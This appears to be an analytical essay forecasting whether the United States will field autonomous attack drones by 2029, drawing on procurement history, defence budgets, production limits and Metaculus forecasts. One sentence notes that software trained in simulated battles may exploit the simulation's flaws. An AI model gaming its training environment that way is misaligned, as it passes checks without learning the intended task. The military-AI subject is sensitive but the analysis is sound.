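| C-2A Greyhound transport plane | Navy is phasing it out | CMV-22 Osprey, also crewed |
| A-10 attack aircraft | Retirement postponed | Still flying |

War can delay an old weapon's retirement. The A-10, for example, will stay in service until at least 2030 because of its success against Iran, according to Rose Covered Glasses (2026), a blog that covers defence contracting.

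**Apache and Shadow.** The Kiowa Warrior was a small crewed helicopter that scouted for ground troops. When the Army retired it, Apache helicopters took over the job, working with Shadow drones that the Army already used to scout for ground brigades. Apache crews could watch a Shadow's video and sometimes steer the drone. But the Shadow cruised at about half the Apache's speed, was noisy, and needed a catapult to take off and a cleared strip to land. These faults help explain why some units left their Shadows at home. The Army ended the pairing in 2025.

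The Army had replaced one aircraft in an existing team with the drone, although it could not keep up with the other. That failure is weak evidence about whether drones can scout. In February 2024 the Army cancelled the crewed scout helicopter it was developing to follow the Kiowa, after spending about $2 billion. Its leaders cited the growing reach and low cost of uncrewed systems and satellites. This is the clearest American case of drones replacing a crewed aircraft, but it barely shows in inventories because the helicopter never entered service.

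The Global Hawk is a large, high-altitude reconnaissance drone that the Air Force bought partly to replace the U-2, a crewed spy plane from the 1950s. In 2012 the Air Force asked to retire one version of the drone and keep the U-2, which it said was cheaper to operate. Congress refused. Two years later the Air Force proposed retiring the U-2 instead, and Congress blocked that too. Congress eventually let the Air Force retire the older Global Hawks. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request includes no purchase or research money for the Air Force's remaining Global Hawks, but those categories exclude the cost of flying them.

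Congress therefore made the Air Force keep both for years, although the service wanted only one. Political support usually protects old weapons, but here it protected the new one as well. Factories, bases and suppliers create local support for drones as they do for tanks and fighters, so uncrewed systems can also stay in service after they stop being useful.

### Ukraine, Russia, China and Poland

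Ukraine spends a larger share of its economy on defence than any of the others. Its 2026 budget set aside about 2.8 trillion hryvnia for defence, some 27% of GDP, and the government relies on foreign partners for much of its civilian spending. In March 2025 the Defence Ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million FPV drones that year for more than 100 billion hryvnia, or roughly $540 each. This was only about 5% of the original 2025 defence budget, but that share excludes donated drones, interceptors and long-range models, and soldiers' pay takes up a large part of the budget.

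Ukraine is also buying older kinds of weapon. In late 2024 President Zelensky said its factories could build 20 Bohdana howitzers a month. In the autumn of 2025 he signed non-binding letters of intent for 100 to 150 Swedish Gripen fighters and up to 100 French Rafales. If foreign support stopped growing, Ukraine would probably cut the fighters first, because it can build FPV drones at home but cannot pay for hundreds of jets itself.

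Russia is already close to the limit of its budget. Its 2026 plan set "national defence" spending at about 12.9 trillion roubles, slightly below the 13.5 trillion planned for 2025, and the government raised value-added tax from 20% to 22% to help pay for the war. President Putin said that Russian troops received more than 1.5 million drones in 2024. Yet Russia also kept refurbishing tanks from Soviet-era storage and, by the counts cited earlier, dropped nearly twice as many glide bombs in 2026 as the year before. The flat budget did not force Russia to choose between drones and these other weapons, at least in its first year. However, much of the budget is secret, and actual spending may have exceeded the plan. The stored tanks will also run out, and keeping a large tank force will then cost far more.

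China's published budget grew by 7.2% in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, reaching about 1.78 trillion yuan. The government does not break the budget down by weapon, so outsiders learn what it buys mainly from what it displays. Its September 2025 parade included new tanks, uncrewed combat aircraft and underwater drones, and the navy commissioned its third carrier two months later. China's 2019 defence white paper reports that the armed forces had cut 300,000 people and were phasing out outdated equipment, while spending continued to rise. This suggests that if growth slowed, Beijing might cut the army again before giving up ships or drones, though the earlier cut also had political aims.

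Poland is buying tanks and drones together on the largest scale in Europe. Since 2022 it has ordered 726 tanks, of which 360 are South Korean K2s and 366 are American Abrams. It also bought 24 Turkish TB2 drones, and in May 2025 signed a framework agreement for nearly 10,000 Warmate one-way attack drones from the Polish firm WB Group. It sent about 300 older tanks, mostly Soviet designs, to Ukraine, so the new tanks have replaced old ones, while the drones have added to the force.

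Larger budgets and borrowing pay for nearly all of this. The government planned to spend about 200 billion zloty on defence in 2026, or 4.8% of GDP, more than twice the share it spent before 2022. If the growth stopped, Poland would still have to pay for its tanks, because it has signed contracts that run to about 2030 and taken loans to finance them. The Senate committee warned that long contracts are also tying up a growing part of the budget in the United States. Poland could more easily shrink its drone orders, since a framework agreement usually sets terms and leaves quantities to later contracts. A budget squeeze could therefore lead Poland to keep buying tanks and cut drones, even if its commanders had come to prefer drones.

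## How should a forecast of military AI deployment use this evidence?

In November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had delivered more than 25,000 systems to American forces in the Middle East that year. Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) describes them in its title as autonomous or counter-drone systems. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* breaks the total down into more than 24,000 defences against drones, over 1,300 one-way attack drones, and over 100 uncrewed boats and submarines. Attack drones made up about 5% of the total, and the description doesn't show that any of them picks its own targets. A prediction of thousands of autonomous systems by 2026 could therefore look right from the title and wrong from the breakdown.

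A forecaster can avoid this kind of argument by working in five steps:

1. Name the quantity to forecast.
2. Choose a reference class, meaning a set of past cases similar enough to supply a starting estimate.
3. Adjust for production, training and countermeasures.
4. Weight the result by the chance of a major war.
5. List in advance the observations that would change the estimate.

The example below is a forecast of whether the United States will field autonomous drones by the end of 2029. Its probabilities are illustrative, and a reader who disagrees with one can replace it and redo the sum.

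### Four quantities

Tan found no agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons", so a forecaster must define the term. Here an autonomous drone is a fully autonomous aircraft that attacks targets on the ground. This excludes drones with terminal guidance and drones that only fly to coordinates.

Even with that settled, "fielded by 2029" could mean any of four things:

- **First fielding:** at least one American unit has such drones and permission to use them.
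- **Number:** units have received 10,000 of them.
- **Task share:** they make a tenth of American strikes on ground targets in a year.
- **Retirement:** the United States has retired a crewed weapon because they took over its work.

A force can easily pass one of these tests and fall far short of another. American forces used 13,629 strike munitions in the first 38 days of the war with Iran. Even if all 1,300 attack drones delivered in 2026 had been autonomous, and crews had launched all of them in those 38 days in addition to the other weapons, the drones would have made up only about 9% of the strike munitions used.

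### Which past cases to compare with

Five American programmes give a rough idea of how long a new uncrewed or automated weapon takes to reach its users in peacetime or a limited war. Steckler provides the dates for LUCAS, Fire Scout and THAAD.

| Programme | Start | First deliveries or clearance for use | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone Dominance, first order | March 2026 | By July 2026 | Under 6 months |
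| LUCAS attack drone | Summer 2025 | December 2025 | Under a year |
| Replicator | August 2023 | By August 2025 | Under 2 years |
| Fire Scout uncrewed helicopter | 2012 | 2019 | 7 years |
| THAAD missile defence | 1992 | 2008 | 16 years |

Three of the five programs delivered within three years, about the time left before the end of 2029. All three bought existing designs or copied one, and in all three people chose the targets. The other two, Fire Scout and THAAD, each had to prove a demanding new ability. THAAD failed its tests for years, and its manufacturer blamed rushed development and poor quality control.

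An autonomous drone resembles both groups. It could be as cheap and simple as LUCAS, but it has something new to prove. A standard way to turn so few cases into a probability is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each group:

existing designs: (3 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 80%

new abilities: (0 + 1) / (2 + 2) = 25%

Weighting the two groups equally gives an estimate of 52.5%, or about 50%, for first fielding. The five programmes are well-known examples, not a random sample, so the estimate could easily be 15 percentage points too high or too low.

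A forecaster could instead look at countries in a large war. Russia reportedly had its V2U drone in service about three years after invading Ukraine. Ukraine claimed that, within four and a half years of the invasion, it had used a drone that chooses its own targets. Both cases suggest that a country in such a war gets its first autonomous drone within a few years, but neither shows a country fielding these drones in large numbers.

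The United States is at war with Iran, but its survival is not at stake. Steckler expects most of the barriers to adoption to remain in a limited war, so the peacetime cases are the better starting point.

### Does adding a weapon get it into service sooner?

All five programmes added to the force without displacing anything, at least at first. This plausibly speeds adoption, because no branch loses money, crews or status to the new weapon, so nobody has much reason to resist it. But the force would change more slowly, because the older units would carry on as before. The competition for money would come later, when somebody has to pay for upkeep and replacements.

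The table gives little support to the claim that weapons are deployed faster when they add to old ones. THAAD added a new layer of missile defence above the Patriot and displaced nothing, yet it took 16 years. Other additions took only a few months, so being an addition can't be what made them fast. Simple, proven designs explain the difference better. Adding weapons without replacing old ones mostly weakens two of Steckler's eight barriers, political opposition and cultural inertia, and leaves the requirements for manufacturing, testing and training unchanged.

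It does not even remove all of the reluctance. A defence official told Steckler that during the fighting with the Houthis in 2024, the captain of an American warship delayed installing an AI software update because of doubts about using it in combat, even though the update did not threaten anybody's weapon or job.

Replacing a weapon can also be quicker than adding one. When the Air Force swapped its Predator drones for Reapers, it already had bases, crews and a budget for the job. A force that adds a weapon has to find all of these.

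The claim about slow change holds up better in peacetime. Dougherty (2026) writes in *Achieving Breakthrough* that American commanders plan to use massed drone strikes to clear a path for armoured forces. This plan keeps the tank units and adds drones to them. He compares it to the ever larger artillery barrages that armies fired ahead of their infantry in the First World War, which he thinks made the stalemate worse. He proposes building new units around robots that fly just above the ground, and he expects the change to take a decade or more.

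In Ukraine, though, both armies added drones to their artillery and tanks, and within about three years this changed how everyone near the front moves. Neither army had planned this, but enemy drones killed soldiers who moved in the old way. A force that is not under fire changes more slowly as it accumulates new weapons. Exercises may create a little of the same pressure. Dougherty reports that Ukrainian drone crews have quickly defeated front-line NATO armoured units in them.

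Suppose a force receives a one-time sum of 90 and spends 30 a year on drones for three years. If a third of the stock then wears out or becomes obsolete every year, the force needs another 30 a year to keep the stock constant. That money has to come out of the regular budget, so drones start competing with other spending in the fourth year.

A large enough programme faces a fight over money before its drones arrive. Senate Republicans, for example, kept only 6% of the one-time money requested for the Pentagon's drone group. A weapon can avoid this fight only while it is cheap. The tendency of new weapons to add to old ones is therefore a small reason to raise the forecast chance that an AI-enabled weapon is first fielded, and a larger reason to lower the chances that it takes over a large share of a task or that an older weapon is retired.

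### Production, training and countermeasures

The United States is already finding it hard to build simple drones quickly. After the first competition, or "Gauntlet", of the Drone Dominance programme in early 2026, the Pentagon wanted eleven companies to deliver half of their orders within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half. More than five months later, they had delivered 13,440 of 22,320 drones, or 60% (Roblin 2026, *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*). Only three companies had finished, and the Pentagon had yet to inspect and accept some of the drones.

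That is about 2,400 drones a month. *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest 'Gauntlet' for Drone Dominance Program* (Harper, 2026) gives the programme's goal as more than 200,000 drones by 2027, well below the 340,000 in the plan announced in December 2025. Reaching 200,000 by the end of 2027 would take almost 12,000 a month from August 2026, nearly five times the early rate. Output will probably rise, because the Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones after the second competition. The designs are improving too. In the second competition, all 11 drones tested at long distance reached 15 km, whereas only 24% of the drones in the first reached 10 km.

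Roblin blames the delays mainly on a shortage of parts. American law keeps cheap Chinese components out of these drones, and other suppliers don't make enough motors, batteries, sensors, chips and navigation systems. The shortage affects autonomous drones more than piloted ones, because the autonomous ones need better sensors and chips.

Training is the next limit. The Army's course for drone operators lasts three weeks and runs six times a year. Steckler thinks the military's existing programmes may be enough for a fleet of a few thousand drones but not for hundreds of thousands. Autonomy should reduce the number of pilots a force needs, but the force would still need people to maintain the drones, plan their missions and keep them clear of friendly aircraft. Commanders would also need rules for using them that don't yet exist.

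Countermeasures affect how many of the delivered drones are still useful. In a war, the useful stock is roughly

monthly output × months before the enemy adapts

A factory making 2,400 drones a month would deliver about 86,000 in three years. If the enemy learns to counter each version within three months, only about 7,200 would be fully useful at any time. New software can make some of the others effective again, but it needs new training images. According to CSIS's *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager Needs*, recognition software requires tens of thousands of labelled images for each type of object, and Maven's large collection of desert scenes would need much more work before it was useful elsewhere. China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt an enemy's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms.

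American defences against drones may also reach units faster than new drones do. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order of September 2026 that aims to cut some approvals to days or weeks and legal reviews to ten days. If other countries do the same, each version of a drone will be useful for a shorter time. This is one reason to count both how many drones a force has and how often it can update them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth makes a similar point in MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, where he says the lesson of Ukraine is the need to adapt, "not that one type of drone wins wars".

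These limits lower the estimate for 10,000 drones far more than the estimate for first fielding, because one unit needs only a few dozen. Suppose the United States does field a first autonomous drone. Perhaps there is a 50% chance that it then orders at least 10,000, since piloted drones are cheaper and soldiers trust them more. If it orders them, perhaps there is a 40% chance that 10,000 reach units by the end of 2029. The chance of all three is

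0.50 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 10%

Each probability in this calculation assumes that the earlier steps have already succeeded. A forecaster who forgets this will usually produce too low an estimate, because the same causes make every step more likely. For example, a government keen enough to approve the first autonomous drone is also more likely to order thousands.

### The chance of a major war

To include the possibility of war with an equal opponent such as China, let w be the chance that one starts before the end of 2029. Then

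P = (1 − w) × P(no major war) + w × P(major war)

The table gives results for a 10% and a 30% chance of war.

| By the end of 2029 | No major war | Major war | Combined, w = 10% | Combined, w = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fielding | 50% | 80% | 53% | 59% |
| 10,000 delivered | 10% | 30% | 12% | 16% |
| A tenth of strikes | 2% | 15% | 3% | 6% |
| Crewed weapon retired | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

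The figures for a major war are lower than they would be if the war began tomorrow, because a war that is equally likely to start at any time in the next three years leaves an average of only about 18 months to react. Steckler also expects an army in a total war to buy cheaper, less capable drones in bulk rather than wait for the most autonomous ones. Forces are no more likely to retire weapons in wartime, because they tend to keep whatever works, as the Air Force is doing with the A-10.

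Tripling the chance of war adds only 6 percentage points to the probability of first fielding. The choice of reference class has a much larger effect. A forecaster who compared the autonomous drone only with existing designs such as LUCAS would start and end at 80%, while one who compared it only with Fire Scout and THAAD would start at 25% and end at 31%. The choice of which quantity to forecast has the largest effect, moving the answer from 53% to 1% on the same facts. Two people who disagree about how soon the United States will have autonomous drones should therefore check what each is counting before they argue about China.

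### What the forecasting platforms expect

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, has a question that approximates first fielding. *When will a G-20 country field fully-autonomous...* (2025) covers lethal AI weapons that need no human approval, and its median forecast is May 2031. Forecasters put a quarter of the probability before late April 2029 and a quarter after July 2037. Drawing a straight line between April 2029 and the median gives about a 33% chance of fielding by the end of 2029.

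That is well below the 53% in the table, even though the G-20 also includes Russia and China. One reason to discount it is that only 17 people had made a forecast. Another is that they did so in 2025, before the United States used LUCAS in combat and before the Army set a deadline for fielding autonomous weapons. But they may also have thought of obstacles that the table leaves out. A government might keep a person nominally approving each attack long after the software could do without one. Giving the two estimates equal weight produces a forecast of 43%.

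The definition is a problem here too. Russia, a G-20 member, reportedly put the V2U into service in early 2025, so if that counted, the event had already happened when the question opened that May. A median of 2031 suggests that most forecasters did not believe the reports or had a stricter test in mind. By contrast, Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?* calls "slaughterbots" (small autonomous killing drones) a regular feature of the battlefield in Ukraine. Founders Pledge, which raises money for charities and funds work against such weapons, seems to use the word for drones that people still fly.

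It is hard to say how good these forecasters are at this subject. Founders Pledge reports that an earlier Metaculus question, on whether an autonomous assassination would occur by 2025, resolved as "no", but one result can't show much about their accuracy.

The possibility of a treaty banning such weapons is only a small reason to lower a forecast of US deployment. Metaculus' *Will the United States sign a Treaty on the Prohibition of Lethal* (2021), based on 48 forecasters, gave a 5% chance that the country would sign one before 2031.

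### How much should progress in frontier AI shorten the estimate?

AI models have improved quickly since most of the programmes in the reference class began. METR, a research organisation that tests them, measures the length of the software tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. In May 2026, it found that this length was at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, compared with a few minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023. Past programmes could not use such models, so a forecast based on those programmes alone may underestimate the pace of deployment.

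People who expect fast deployment think better models will help. The recognition software on small drones has mostly stopped improving, but a large model on the ground could help train the small model on the drone. It could also label images, a job for which Maven had a team of 400 people. If a model did most of that work, engineers might be able to adapt a drone to a new region or a new decoy in days. AI can also write much of the code, and the Pentagon's rules call it "a significant force multiplier", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Small teams could already move fast without such help. CSIS cites two Ukrainian volunteers who in 2022 built software that found camouflaged targets and got it to soldiers within weeks.

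People who expect slow deployment reply that software seldom delays a weapon. CSIS gives the example of a factory that makes 10 engines and 100 wheels a month. It can build only 10 cars, even if AI triples its output of wheels. Motors and batteries limit the production of American drones in the same way. Testing also takes time. The Pentagon's rules treat AI-written code as unverified and require people to review any change that affects safety. The military can also be slow when no technology is involved. Steckler notes that the Army took twelve years to replace its fitness test.

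A lack of data may be an even harder limit. Steckler reports that Waymo has data from more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its robotaxis operate, and that no army has anything similar for a battlefield. Simulated battles are only a partial answer, because software trained in them may learn to exploit the simulation's flaws instead of learning useful tactics.

Suppose it takes 48 months to field an autonomous drone, with 12 months each for recognition software, testing and approval, parts and production, and unit training.

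| | Software | Testing | Production | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI help | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 48 |
| AI makes software four times faster | 3 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 39 |
| AI also halves testing and production | 3 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 27 |

If AI speeds up only the software, the drone arrives nine months earlier. If it also speeds up testing and production, the drone arrives 21 months earlier. But the phases can overlap, and if all four ran at the same time, faster software would save nothing, because the other three would still take 12 months. The evidence on parts and training suggests that saving a few months is more realistic for small drones than saving nearly two years.

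Better AI models should help decision-support software such as Maven much more than they help autonomous drones, because the software needs no motors or batteries. The same AI progress could therefore shorten the forecast time to deployment a lot for targeting software but only slightly for autonomous drones.

General forecasts of AI progress are difficult to apply directly to military deployment. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted under the researchers' direction, distinguishes forecasts of what AI can do, where people deploy it, and how far it transforms society. In a survey it cites, AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of that 69-year gap comes from the wording of the questions,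 which Sarma and colleagues note can shift an answer by 10 to 15 years. Even so, the surveyed researchers evidently expected deployment to lag far behind ability.

Both dates had moved earlier since the previous survey, and some leaders of AI companies expect human-level AI within one to four years. A forecaster can treat that as a separate scenario. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI becomes good enough before 2029 to raise the chance of first fielding from 50% to 75%, and the chance of 10,000 drones from 10% to 25%. Without a major war, the estimates become

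first fielding: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 75% = 55%

10,000 delivered: 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 25% = 13%

Even a fairly generous allowance for rapid progress therefore raises one estimate by 5 points and the other by 3. It would raise a forecast for 2035 by much more, because factories and training programmes would have time to catch up with the software.

### Observations that would change the estimate

Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing triggers in advance for revisiting an assumption. Two of their triggers are AI completing multi-week software projects without help and AI automating more than half of AI research. METR's 16-hour figure is about two working days, and METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, according to ratings by Anthropic's own models. Neither trigger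 has clearly been met, but both could be before 2029.

For autonomous drones, observations closer to the weapon would be more useful:

| Observation | When to look | Estimate it should change |
|---|---|---|
| Drone Dominance competitions include drones that attack without an operator | About March and autumn 2027 | First fielding |
| The Army fields "autonomous fires" | By September 2028, its deadline | First fielding |
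| Companies deliver orders on schedule, with parts made outside China | Through 2027 | 10,000 delivered |
| Congress puts billions for drones in the regular budget | Each year's spending law | 10,000 delivered |
| Ukraine or Russia mass-produces drones that choose targets | Any time | All of the major-war figures |
| The military orders fewer crewed aircraft or tanks and cites drones as the reason | Yearly budget requests | Retirement |

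The Army's deadline comes from guidance issued in October 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. "Autonomous fires" may mean uncrewed launchers whose targets people still choose. If so, meeting the deadline should not change the estimate.

Suppose the final Drone Dominance competition, due in about autumn 2027, could include a class of drones that attack without an operator. A forecaster might think there is a 60% chance of seeing this if the United States is going to field autonomous drones by the end of 2029, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The observation is then three times as likely in the first case, so it triples the odds. Starting from 53%:

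odds before: 53 / 47 ≈ 1.13

odds after: 1.13 × 3 ≈ 3.4, or a probability of 77%

If the competition has no such class, the odds fall by half (40% divided by 80%) and the probability drops to 36%. Forecasters often forget to count the absence of an expected event as evidence.

Announcements and requests deserve much less weight, as Replicator's shortfall showed. The leaders of the Pentagon's new drone effort have set themselves a stricter standard, writing in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* that competitions, exercises and combat will determine "which systems scale, and which are cut". They haven't said when operational testing will begin. If they do cut drones that perform badly, a cancelled programme will be a sign that testing works, and not necessarily a setback for autonomy.

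Forecasters could use another test from Hegseth's September order on counter-drone weapons, which counts delivery as a success only if operators can use the system lawfully and safely. By that test, 10,000 autonomous drones in a warehouse would count as zero until the Army had trained the units, written the rules and authorized someone to launch them.
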